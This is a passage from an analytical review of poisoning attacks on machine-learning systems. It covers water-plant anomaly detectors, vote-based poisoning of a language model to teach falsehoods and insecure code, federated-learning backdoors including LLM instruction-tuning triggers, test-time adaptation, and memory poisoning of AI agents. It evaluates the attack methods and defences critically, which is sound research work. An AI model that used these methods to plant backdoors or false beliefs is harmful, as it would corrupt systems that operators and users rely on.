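Kravchik and colleagues tried this with data from a small research water-treatment plant in Singapore. They chose seven attacks in which a false water level would cause a tank to overflow or run too low, and let the attacker control one sensor. Each poisoned sample was a stretch of false readings. When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, all seven attacks succeeded, after 1 to 11 poisoned samples. When it examined 30 at a time, six succeeded, after 5 to 39.

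The researchers retrained the detector after every sample, but if it were retrained weekly, 39 samples would take nine months. Kravchik and colleagues warn that in a long attack, normal changes in the plant may undo the poisoning, and a human operator is more likely to notice something wrong. Lowering the alert threshold also made several attacks fail, although setting it too low would cause false alarms.

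A plant's controllers react to false sensor readings, which an experiment on recorded data can't reproduce. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests attacks on a simulated chemical plant. There, the controllers' reactions to poisoned readings could shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. To avoid this, the researchers trained one extra model to predict how other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns. All four planned attacks then succeeded after between 4 and 11 samples. The detector raised no alerts in three of them, and in the fourth it raised alerts only just before the shutdown, too late to help.

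### Teaching a language model through votes

Developers of language models also retrain them on users' reactions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers. That limit seems to prevent the attacker from teaching the model a new falsehood, because a user can only reward answers the model has already produced.

The researchers got around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true sentence and a false one, such as a statement that a "wag" is an animal living in the African jungle. They then rewarded the false answer and penalised the true one. The random choice matters because voting has little effect on an answer the model almost never or almost always gives.

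For the main experiment, they trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, once on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10 percent of them poisoned. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the invented animal, the model chose the false one 5 percent of the time before the attack and 51 percent afterwards. The second figure rose to 65 percent when the attacker had added an ordinary question, such as "What is a Wag?", to the coin-flip prompt.

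The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 percent were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time.

It was easier to teach the model to write insecure code. After the model was trained on the standard set of 2,000 examples, 60 percent of the programs it wrote switched off a check of a website's security certificate. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

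They also tried direct preference optimisation, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They report an effect of 11 percent on the two-choice questions and 5 percent on open-ended ones, and call this comparable to the main result. That seems generous, given how large the main effect was.

### How hard are these attacks in practice?

None of the attackers in this table had the control over training that NIST AI 100-2 describes as necessary, but several had other advantages that an outsider might lack.

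| Experiment | Attacker's share of the data | Retraining cycles | Source of labels | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter (Nelson and colleagues) | 1 percent of messages, but most of the words | One | The operator, correctly | Email and knowledge of the victims' language |
| Network traffic (Rubinstein and colleagues) | 4 to 10 percent extra traffic on the affected links, or 5 percent weekly growth | One, or three for gradual poisoning | None | A compromised part of the network |
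| Water plant (Kravchik and colleagues) | One of three or four signals; up to 39 samples | One per sample | The detector's own alerts | Control of a sensor and full knowledge of the detector |
| Simulated chemical plant (Kravchik and colleagues) | One of three or four signals; 4 to 11 samples | One per sample | The detector's own alerts | The same, plus a simulator of the plant |
| Language model (*LLM Hypnosis*) | 10 percent of 2,000 examples in the main test | One | The attacker, by voting | An ordinary account and no limit on votes |

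The plant attacks are the hardest to carry out. Kravchik and colleagues argue that a well-informed attacker is realistic because state-sponsored groups often target industrial systems. An attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule can wait longer between samples. However, knowing the detector's design seems essential. In their 2022 tests on artificial data, poison prepared for an autoencoder failed against a different type of neural network in all 70 configurations, although it brought the detector closer to accepting the attack.

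The network attack requires less knowledge, since even random junk traffic had some effect, but the attacker must first compromise part of the network. The spam attack is the most accessible, because anyone can send email and an operator who trains on all incoming mail will include the attacker's messages. The attacker does not need to trick the operator into mislabeling them.

The attack on language models is harder to judge. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, but the researchers put all the malicious votes straight into the training data. A real developer might first remove prompts that tell a model to flip a coin and repeat a sentence. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

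The number of votes an attacker would need is also uncertain. *LLM Hypnosis* concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without poisoning. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, which describes an attack through training responses rather than votes, found the opposite. Its attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, where the poisoned share is the same.

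The two findings have very different implications for a large developer. Suppose it trains on a million votes and accepts at most 20 from each account, following Bursztein's advice to limit each user's contribution. If 200 malicious votes are enough regardless of the total, an attacker needs ten accounts. If the attack requires 10 percent of the data, the attacker needs 100,000 votes from 5,000 accounts, which might be possible for an organised spam group but not for one annoyed customer.

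## What if the system learns while it is running?

A system that learns online can classify an input and then update its model with it within a fraction of a second. An attacker can therefore use the same input to target both deployment and training. How much damage the attacker can do depends mainly on how much past data the system keeps and how much legitimate data arrives at the same time.

### Testing and learning on the same input

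Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple detector that looks for attacks on a web server. It treats each request to the server as a point in space, with similar requests close together, and keeps track of the centre, which is an average of the requests it has accepted. For each new request, the detector:

1. measures the distance between the request and the centre;
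2. raises an alarm and discards the request if that distance is greater than a fixed radius, *r*;
3. otherwise accepts the request and moves the centre slightly towards it.

Measuring the distance and deciding whether to raise an alarm belong to the deployment stage, because the detector is applying what it has learned to a new input. Moving the centre belongs to the training stage, because the centre is the only thing the detector learns. The same request from an attacker can therefore arrive at both training time and deployment time.

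The attacker only needs to be able to send the system more training data. Kloft and Laskov call this "append" permission and distinguish it from "write" permission, which would let someone alter existing training data. Anyone who can reach a public web server has append permission.

Researchers have had trouble fitting learning during operation into stages. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) separated causative from exploratory attacks by their influence on training, not by their timing, and warned that online learning may make causative attacks easier. Kloft and Laskov tied the distinction to timing. In their 2010 report, which has the same title as their 2012 article, an attack during deployment could be either causative or exploratory. The 2012 article lists only "exploratory" for deployment but still classes the attack on the running detector as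 causative, so the 2010 wording fits that example better.

### How far can an attacker move the centre?

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the radius. If the request is 4*r* from the centre, the attacker has to move the centre 3*r* towards it to make the request just close enough to pass.

The attacker's best choice is a point exactly *r* from the centre, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector would discard anything farther away, and anything nearer would pull the centre less. The accepted region moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next point slightly farther in that direction.

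In a detector with a fixed memory of *n* points, each new point *x* has a weight of 1/*n*, and the centre *c* moves to

*c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*.

Since *x* is at distance *r*, each attack point moves the centre by *r*/*n*. To move it by a total distance *D*, the attacker needs *nD*/*r* points. With *n* = 1,000 and *D* = 3*r*, that is 3,000 points.

If the detector instead starts with *n* clean points and keeps everything it accepts, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first attack point is one of *n* + 1 and moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next moves it by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points,

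*D* = *r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≤ *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Solving for *i* shows that the attacker needs at least *n*(e^(*D*/*r*) − 1) points. For the same values of *n* and *D*, this minimum is about 19,086, while adding up the fractions themselves gives 19,096. The gap between fixed and growing memory widens quickly with distance. Moving the centre by 6*r* takes 6,000 points with a fixed memory but more than 402,000 with a growing one.

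Kloft and Laskov credit the result for growing memory to a 2006 paper by Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph. Barreno and colleagues, including Nelson and Joseph, give the same minimum. Kloft and Laskov added a new proof and the result for fixed memory. Both also appear in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). One line of their printed proof mistakenly gives the first attack point a weight of 1/*n* instead of 1/(*n* + 1), which would contradict the formula they are proving, but the sum that follows has the right terms and the result holds.

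If the detector's memory keeps growing, each new point counts for less, whether it is malicious or honest. This makes poisoning harder, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly when normal traffic changes, which defeats the purpose of learning online.

Barreno and colleagues calculated that an attacker needs more points when there are fewer updates. Their method can be extended to a detector that starts with 1,000 clean points, keeps every point it accepts and refits only once a month. The detector accepts only points within *r* of the present centre, so a single refit moves the centre by less than *r*, however many points the attacker sends. Moving the centre by 3*r* therefore takes at least four months.

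| Memory | Updates | Attack points needed for a shift of 3*r* |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,000 points | After every point | 3,000 |
| Growing from 1,000 points | After every point | 19,096 |
| Growing from 1,000 points | Twelve monthly refits | About 30,600 |
| Growing from 1,000 points | Four monthly refits | 255,000 |

Online learning thus saves the attacker both points and time, even before counting the inspection that an operator could carry out between refits.

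### The effect of honest traffic

So far the attacker has supplied every point, which is unlikely on a busy server. If the attacker supplies only a fraction *v* of the points, honest requests keep pulling the centre back. In the detector with fixed memory, an attack point still moves the centre forward by *r*/*n*. An honest point comes from somewhere around the original centre, so on average it moves a centre that has shifted by *D* back by *D*/*n*. The two effects balance when

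*vr* = (1 − *v*)*D*, or *D* = *rv*/(1 − *v*).

If the attacker supplies a fifth of the traffic (*v* = 0.2), the expected shift can't exceed 0.25*r*, however long the attack continues. With *n* = 1,000, the expected shift is already about 0.23*r* after 3,000 points, 600 of them from the attacker. An attacker with full control would have moved the centre by 3*r* in the same time. To hold an average shift of 3*r* against honest traffic, the attacker would have to supply at least three-quarters of all points.

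The 2012 article has a misprint here. Kloft and Laskov write that the attack fails if the malicious request's distance from the original centre, in units of the radius *r*, is less than *v*/(1 − *v*). The distance should instead be greater than 1 + *v*/(1 − *v*), where the 1 accounts for the radius itself, because the detector already accepts anything within *r*. At *v* = 0.2, the attack fails on average if the request lies more than 1.25*r* from the original centre.

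The calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The detector starts from clean data, and its radius never changes.
- The attacker always knows where the centre is and can construct a request for any point in the space.
- Honest requests arrive independently of one another, and their average stays at the original centre.
- The detector accepts every honest request, even after the centre has moved.

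An attacker who can watch the same traffic can estimate the centre, so knowing it is less of an advantage than it seems. The assumption about accepting honest requests is more doubtful. As the centre moves, the detector may begin to reject honest requests on the far side, and those requests then stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a version in which this can happen but the operator restores a safe copy of the detector whenever it rejects more than a set share of honest traffic. If that share is 1 percent, the limit at *v* = 0.2 rises only from 0.25*r* to about 0.26*r*. This analysis assumes that honest traffic is spread evenly on both sides of the centre along the line of the attack.

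Whether a limit of 0.25*r* offers any protection depends on how unusual real attacks look. In the 2010 report, Kloft and Laskov trained the detector on 250 real requests to a research institute's web server and tried to get 20 kinds of real attack past it. The attacker controlled all the traffic and needed to replace fewer than 90 requests, at most 35 percent of the original number of points. At least one attack needed no poisoning. The centre moved about half as far per point as the fixed-memory formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to approximations in turning ideal attack points into real web requests. The hardest attack therefore needed a shift of only about 0.18*r*. If that rough figure is right, an attacker with a fifth of the traffic could have got all 20 through without exceeding the limit.

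The attacker could also hide the malicious data in the body of a type of web request that doesn't need one. Servers should ignore that body, but the detector will learn from it.

### Models that adapt to the inputs they classify

Most test-time adaptation methods process unlabelled images in batches. They can change two things in the model, and the difference matters for classifying attacks.

Nearly all of them change the normalisation statistics. Many image classifiers contain layers that subtract the mean from the values passing through them and divide by the standard deviation. An ordinary classifier uses a mean and standard deviation measured on its training data, while an adaptive one recalculates them from the current batch.

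Some methods also take a small training step on the batch. They usually adjust only the parameters that those same layers use to rescale and shift their output. The batch has no correct labels, so these methods need another training objective. TENT trains the model to make more confident predictions, while other methods treat the model's own predictions as labels.

Because the statistics come from the whole batch, one person's image can change the prediction for another's. For example, a batch might contain 19 images from honest users and one from an attacker. At some point in the model, the honest users' images on their own have values with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so a value of 11 would normalise to (11 − 10)/2, or +0.5. The attacker's image has a value of 50, which raises the mean to 12 and the standard deviation to about 8.9. The 11 now normalises to about −0.11, so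 the next layer receives a negative value instead of a positive one, even though the honest user's image hasn't changed.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, searched for malicious images that would push such changes in a chosen direction. They tested the attack on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects. When malicious images made up 5 percent of each batch, the system gave a chosen benign image a chosen wrong label more than 92 percent of the time. An attacker could also try to raise the error rate for the whole batch, or limit the effect on other images to make the attack harder to notice. Methods that adapt to one image at a time avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that these usually perform worse.

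In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong and colleagues (2023) prepared malicious images on a substitute model and used them to attack the real one. They seriously reduced the accuracy of four adaptation methods, including TENT, but found that the models inevitably recovered. The moving-average detector would also recover, since legitimate points would gradually draw its centre back once the attacker stopped. Cong and colleagues point out that a temporary drop in accuracy could still cause an accident.

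### Were the attackers too powerful?

Su, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) that both studies may exaggerate the danger. Wu and colleagues let the attacker read the model's current parameters and see the other users' images. Their example is a malicious insider, but an ordinary customer of an online service could do neither. Su and colleagues also object that Cong and colleagues' attacker inserts all the poisoned images before the model starts adapting to ordinary inputs. On a real service, the model would be adapting to other users' images as well as the attacker's.

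Another objection is that an adaptive model may change with every image an attacker submits. On a fixed model, the attacker can submit slightly altered copies of an image and compare the answers, but on an adaptive model each answer may come from a different version of the model. Many trials could also set off an alarm. Su and colleagues therefore count every submitted image, even a harmless one, towards the attacker's budget.

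The attacker that Su and colleagues study knows only the original model, which is often public, and the live service's answers to the attacker's own queries. The attacker adjusts a private copy of the model until its answers resemble those of the live service, then uses it to design the next malicious images. Su and colleagues report that this works about as well as having the live model's parameters. They also keep the malicious images similar to normal ones in the features the model extracts, because poison that looks very different has less effect on how the model treats normal images.

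| Study | What the attacker can see | When the malicious images arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current parameters and other users' images | In the same batch as the target | Over 92 percent success with 5 percent malicious images |
| Cong and colleagues | A substitute model | Before ordinary adaptation begins | Large drop in accuracy, then recovery |
| Su and colleagues | The original model and answers to the attacker's own queries | Mixed with other users' images | Attack works, but adaptation is "more robust than previously believed" |

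Su and colleagues found the adaptation methods sturdier than earlier work suggested, but they also report that their attack beats the earlier ones despite its restrictions, and they call the risk significant. Both findings can be true if the earlier attacks owed much of their success to unrealistic advantages. The 92 percent figure is then best read as what an insider could achieve, and we can infer little from it about what an outsider with an account could do.

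Several of the protections that Su and colleagues recommend resemble features of the moving-average detector. One is to average the model's parameters over many updates, which reduces the weight of each batch just as a larger *n* reduces the weight of each point. Another is to occasionally reset randomly chosen parameters to their original values, which pulls the model back towards its starting point as honest traffic does for the detector. Su and colleagues also suggest ignoring images about which the model is unsure. An attacker can counter this with images that the model classifies confidently but wrongly, and they built a version of their attack that does so.

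### Evasion, poisoning or neither?

Wu and colleagues distinguish their attack from evasion because the images the model gets wrong are unaltered, which is a good reason. They also distinguish it from data poisoning because the attacker submits only unlabelled test images. That is less convincing, since poisoning doesn't require labels. Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned a network detector that used no labels.

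It is more useful to ask how long the change lasts. The model recalculates its normalisation statistics for each batch, so an attacker who changes only these statistics disturbs the other images in that batch but has no lasting effect on the model. It is hard to call this training. A change to the rescaling parameters carries over to later batches, so malicious images that cause one have poisoned the model in the usual sense, even though they arrived as ordinary inputs.

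In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues ignored the parameter step when designing the malicious images and relied on the statistics. Su and colleagues object that such images may be tailored to the current batch instead of attacking the adaptation process. The high success rate is therefore good evidence that users in the same batch can harm one another, but weaker evidence that an attacker can do lasting damage to the model.

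### Does stored memory count as learning?

A document planted in a retrieval database, or a false note in an AI agent's memory, may change the system's behaviour for months without changing any of its parameters. The terms used for these attacks reflect a disagreement about what learning is. MITRE lists the attacks separately from training data poisoning, while OWASP's material on agents uses the term "memory poisoning".

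One argument for counting this as poisoning of learning is that an engineer can often choose whether to store examples or parameters. One version of Kloft and Laskov's detector stores 1,000 points, replaces a random old one whenever a new one arrives, and averages them to find their centre. Another stores only the centre. Kloft and Laskov found that the same number of attack points moves both centres the same distance on average. It would be odd to say that the attacker had corrupted what one detector learned but not what the other did, just because one keeps its examples.

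A nearest-neighbour classifier is a stronger example. It stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. It has no parameters to fit, so it would have no training stage under a definition that requires fitting. Yet someone who inserts false labels into its examples has surely poisoned it. A language model that searches a database for the most relevant passage works somewhat similarly.

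The main argument against calling this training is that a language model handles a retrieved document much as it handles the user's question. If the user had pasted the same false document into the conversation, the model would probably have given the same answer, and nobody would say it had been trained. On this view, the attacker has planted an input that the system will read later. NIST treats the attack roughly this way when discussing it under indirect prompt injection.

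Another reason to keep the two apart is that an operator can delete a planted document but has to retrain a poisoned model. It therefore seems better to reserve "training stage" for fitting parameters.

Even so, deletion works as long as the system has kept the bad data separate from everything else, which isn't quite the same as whether it has parameters. If the detector stores its points, an operator who can identify the attacker's can delete them and calculate a new centre from the rest. This isn't possible in the version that stores only the centre, because the detector has already merged every point into one average.

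False information in an agent's memory may spread to other records. The office assistant that saved a false bank account number, for example, might copy it into a summary of the supplier's details and a template for future payments. No parameter would change, but if an operator deleted only the original note, the false number would remain in the summary and the template, and the assistant might use it for the next invoice.

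## At what stage does a poisoned federated update arrive?

A poisoned federated update arrives in the training stage, because the server is fitting a model when it receives the update. But the update often comes from a phone whose owner is already using a released version of that model. Training and use can overlap for months, so the label "training-time" is correct, but readers can infer little from it about when users will encounter the poisoned behaviour.

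### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems combine updates by federated averaging. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back an update, which is the difference between its trained copy and the model it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

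Suppose a phone keyboard suggests words using a model with a single parameter, currently 4.0. (Real models have millions.) The server picks five phones. After training, their copies have the values 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.3, so the updates are +0.2, −0.1, +0.1, 0 and +0.3. The average update is +0.1, so the new model's parameter is 4.1.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as

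*G*′ = *G* + (*η*/*n*) × [(*L*₁ − *G*) + … + (*L*ₘ − *G*)],

where *G* is the old model, *G*′ the new one, *L*₁ to *L*ₘ the copies trained by the *m* chosen participants, and *n* the number of participants in the whole system. The operator sets *η*, which controls how far the model moves in each round. If *η* = *n*/*m*, the server adds the full average, as in the keyboard example.

### How one participant can outweigh the rest

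Suppose the fifth phone belongs to an attacker who wants the parameter to be 9.0. The attacker trains a copy with that value and sends the difference, +5.0. The other four updates add up to +0.2, so the average is 5.2/5 = 1.04 and the parameter moves to 5.04. Updates from honest phones will probably move it back in later rounds.

The attacker does much better by multiplying the update by five before sending it. The average is then (0.2 + 25)/5 = 5.04, and the model moves to 9.04, almost where the attacker wanted it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement and write the multiplier as *n*/*η*. The method works best once the model has nearly finished learning, because honest updates then mostly cancel out. An attacker who doesn't know the right multiplier can raise it a little each round and check the effect.

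Limiting the size of updates blocks the simple version of this attack. If the server shrinks any update larger than 0.5 to 0.5, the attacker's +25 becomes +0.5 and the model moves only to 4.14. The limit doesn't change the honest updates, which are all smaller than 0.5. The attacker can contribute at most 0.1 per round, and would need at least 50 rounds to move the parameter by 5, even if the server selected that phone every time and no honest updates counteracted the attack.

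The size of a model update is usually the square root of the sum of its squared values. An update of (3, 4) has size 5, and a limit of 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The direction stays the same, so an attacker who needs only a small change may still get it through. The size an attacker needs depends on the goal. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught a model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the update had a size of about 53. The size was only 37 for the more common word "amazing" and 90 for the rare word "palatable".

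### False data or a false update?

Falsifying the data on a phone is data poisoning, while changing the update or the program that computes it is model poisoning. Model replacement involves both, since the attacker trains on false examples and then scales up the resulting update, but the scaling makes it model poisoning.

Poisoning the training data gives an attacker less control over an update than editing the update directly. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that false data can produce only updates that the normal program would compute from some data. It illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. If one input rises slightly, the output rises by the same amount or not at all, so the program can record only a slope of 1 or 0. An attacker who edits the update can write in any number, but must first break into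 the device. Poisoning the data may require only typing on it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with false data alone in two experiments. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. In the second, about 80,000 Reddit users represented phone owners and trained a model to predict the next word.

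| Test | Model replacement | False data alone |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, chosen for one round | Backdoor works almost 100 percent of the time immediately afterwards | Fails |
| Images, repeated attack | 1 percent of participants | 20 percent for the same success |
| Words, repeated attack, 50 percent success | 0.01 percent of participants | 2.5 percent |

In the word test, 0.01 percent of participants is 8 and 2.5 percent is 2,000, although the paper's introduction gives 400 for false data. Even at 400, false data required 50 times as many participants.

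The trigger for these backdoors is an ordinary sentence or a car with stripes. Any user can set it off by accident, so the attacker doesn't have to act again after the training stage. In the invented malware detector example, the attacker had to send out a file containing the trigger.

### Two models on one phone

Shejwalkar and colleagues note that in production systems, the model a phone uses and the model it helps to train are separate copies. A phone's keyboard might use version 7 to suggest words during the day, then download a draft of version 8 at night, train it and send back an update. Version 7 is in the deployment stage and version 8 is in the training stage. Stages of learning apply to models, so the phone itself isn't in either one.

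An attacker can't learn version 8's parameters by studying version 7's suggestions, so they have to break into the phone to tailor an update to the draft.

Researchers use the word "deployment" for different points in this process. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) place it after training, warning that training usually continues, so a backdoor "may not survive until deployment". Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe models that participants keep updating "throughout their deployment". Both descriptions can be accurate, because one operator may test a version for weeks before releasing it while another sends each new average straight to users.

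Federated learning also changes the second of the five moments, storage. Some operators use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the updates. The server then has no separate record of the bad update to delete. To undo the damage, the operator has to return to a model from before that round or train the backdoor out of the current one. Enforcing a size limit is also harder, because the server can't measure each update without an additional mechanism.

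### How long does a backdoor last?

Honest participants gradually overwrite a backdoor once the attacker stops taking part. In the word experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even a backdoor with a common trigger and a rare target word remained effective for more than 20 rounds after a single poisoned update. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds of a 10,000-round run soon disappeared, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last. Early honest updates are large and point in similar directions, so they overwrite the backdoor. A mature model is therefore a better target, and it is also the kind people are likely to be using.

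Zhang and colleagues designed an attack to make backdoors last longer. The attacker looks at how the model changed in the previous round to find the parameters that honest participants alter most, then puts the backdoor in the other parameters, where later updates are less likely to disturb it. In all the experiments, the server limited the size of updates, using the tightest limit that didn't interfere with normal learning.

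The table gives the number of rounds after the attacker left before the backdoor's success rate fell below 50 percent in word-prediction tests.

| Test | Ordinary backdoor | *Neurotoxin* |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 devices per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |
| Server adds a little random noise | 13 | 41 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the attacker took part in a different number of rounds in different tests. In the test with 100 devices per round, only 150 of 300,000 updates (0.05 percent) were malicious, but the attacker had one device in every round of the attack. If an attacker instead controlled 0.05 percent of all devices and the server chose 100 at random each round, a malicious one would appear in about one round in 20. The same 150 updates would then be spread over about 3,000 rounds, giving honest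 participants time to repair much of the damage in between.

Sixty-seven rounds take about 11 hours if the server completes one every ten minutes, and more than two months if it completes one a night.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that earlier studies assumed attackers could control far more devices than is realistic. Some studies put the figure at 25 percent of participants, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's keyboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The researchers consider up to 0.1 percent realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

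Even 0.01 percent of a billion phones is 100,000. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per device, buying them would cost $2.5 million, plus the pay of engineers to keep the malicious software working. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone who had broken into that many phones could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

They then tested attacks meant to reduce a model's general accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, false data from 0.1 percent of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent with plain averaging. False updates from 0.01 percent of participants lowered it to 82.9 percent. Limiting the size of updates kept the loss under 1 percentage point in the realistic range and did not itself reduce accuracy. Capping the amount of data each participant could use worked well against false data.

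This is good evidence for limiting update sizes, but weaker evidence that plain averaging is safe. The CIFAR-10 test had 1,000 participants, so a 0.01 percent share would be a tenth of one participant. A test on handwritten characters, with 34,000 participants, is a better guide at that share, but the paper puts the loss from false updates at 10 percentage points in its introduction and about 2 in a later section.

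Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without the attack. A model that did well for 400 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. This measure may be acceptable if the operator trains once and keeps the best version, but it is less suitable for a service that keeps training, because its users receive whichever version the operator releases next.

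Random selection protects the model only for a while. If 0.01 percent of devices are malicious and each round has 50 participants, a malicious update arrives about once in 200 rounds, or about 25 times in 5,000 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1 percent of participants sending false updates. When the size of updates was limited, accuracy fell by less than 5 percent.

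Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to backdoors. They studied only attacks on general accuracy, and they acknowledge in an appendix that simple false labels can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a word backdoor with 8 participants, or 0.01 percent of the total, which is the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic. But that attack relied on scaling up updates with no limit on their size. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a limit and some noise, the attacker needed at least 5 percent of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000.

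### Newer tests, including language models

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) largely support the argument about robustness and extend it to backdoors. They reimplemented six backdoor attacks, including model replacement and *Neurotoxin*, and nine attacks on general accuracy. The server chose 10 of 100 participants at random in each round, between 1 and 10 percent of participants were malicious, and nobody scaled up an update. Participants also differed in their data, computing power and connections. Under these conditions, some attacks still worked, but several that had seemed reliable failed or visibly harmed normal performance, and results varied more between data sets.

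The paper is an unfinished preprint with editing notes left in, so its results deserve some caution. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server chooses a tenth of participants each round, the chance of an attack lasting five rounds is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This proves less than it seems to, because it is only the chance that the server picks one particular device in five particular rounds. Model replacement needs only one selection, and a service that trains for months will choose the device many times. Chen and colleagues exclude scaling because they found that it harms normal accuracy, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such effect.

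Their survey covers 14 federated learning platforms, only three of which list an aggregation method designed to resist malicious updates. Most offer differential privacy, a technique for protecting participants' data that normally limits the size of updates, so these platforms may be better protected than the survey suggests. Only four of the nine platforms from companies list secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the operator, so many operators could still inspect each update.

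Language models raise a different problem, because the poison can arrive through honest participants. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), 10 participants fine-tuned two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, to answer questions. Everyone followed the rules, but some of the training data contained a backdoor. In practice, such data might come from public collections or crowd workers. One version of the backdoor used the ordinary word "Firstly" as its trigger.

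When 10 percent of the data was poisoned and spread across all participants, the backdoor worked between 93 and nearly 100 percent of the time. With 2 percent, it still worked more than 70 percent of the time. But it worked less than 1 percent of the time when only one participant in ten had poisoned data, and more than 60 percent when four in ten did. Two of the three defences Zhao and colleagues tested kept the backdoor's success near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, so their description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" here is too strong. Those two defences look for updates that differ from the majority, so they fail when most participants have poisoned data.

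These results show that the share of compromised devices can be the wrong measure, since it was zero in this experiment, but they don't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues. The share of poisoned data is a better basis for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed each data poisoner up to 100 times as much data as an average participant, so 0.1 percent of participants could supply about 9 percent of all the data. Roughly the same amount of poisoned data that barely affected general accuracy in their tests could plant a reliable backdoor in a language model.

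| Study | Attacker's share | Aim of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 0.01 percent of participants (words), 1 percent (images) | Backdoor |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Up to 0.1 percent of participants with false data, 0.01 percent with false updates | Lower accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.05 to 1 percent of updates | Backdoor |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 to 10 percent of participants | Both |
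| Zhao and colleagues | No participants; 2 to 10 percent of data when spread evenly | Backdoor |

Chen and colleagues' "practical" range is at least ten times higher than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed, so even researchers who criticise unrealistic assumptions disagree about what share is realistic.

Other work on language models is still at an early stage. *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes a defence against poisoned data scattered among participants, and *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning "underexplored". In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server itself plants the backdoor, so limiting participants' updates would not help. The resulting models answer ordinary questions almost exactly as clean ones do.

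### What the label says about months of continuous training

In a federated system, the label "training-time" directs an operator to the server, the place to stop a false update before it becomes part of the average. The label doesn't show which model version the attack will affect, or whether any version will still contain the backdoor when it reaches users.

Whether a training-time attack on a product in daily use reaches users can depend on when the last poisoned update arrives. Suppose a keyboard company completes one training round an hour and releases a new version on the first of each month. An attacker plants a backdoor that lasts 67 rounds, or just under three days. If the attacker's last update arrives on 3 March, the backdoor will have largely faded by 6 March, and the 1 April version will probably be safe. If it arrives on 31 March, the April version will contain a working backdoor.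 The server's model will have mostly lost the backdoor by 3 April, but phones will keep the released copy until 1 May.

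## Do the four documents file the same attack in the same place?

The four documents differ on where they place an attack in which an outsider slowly poisons a detector that its operator keeps retraining. NIST and OWASP's AI Exchange place it in training, ENISA's 2021 report covers both training and use, and ATLAS gives no stage. These placements are compatible because the four bodies sort attacks by different criteria. Published mappings between the documents match attack names but leave out the stage.

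### A water plant with one false sensor

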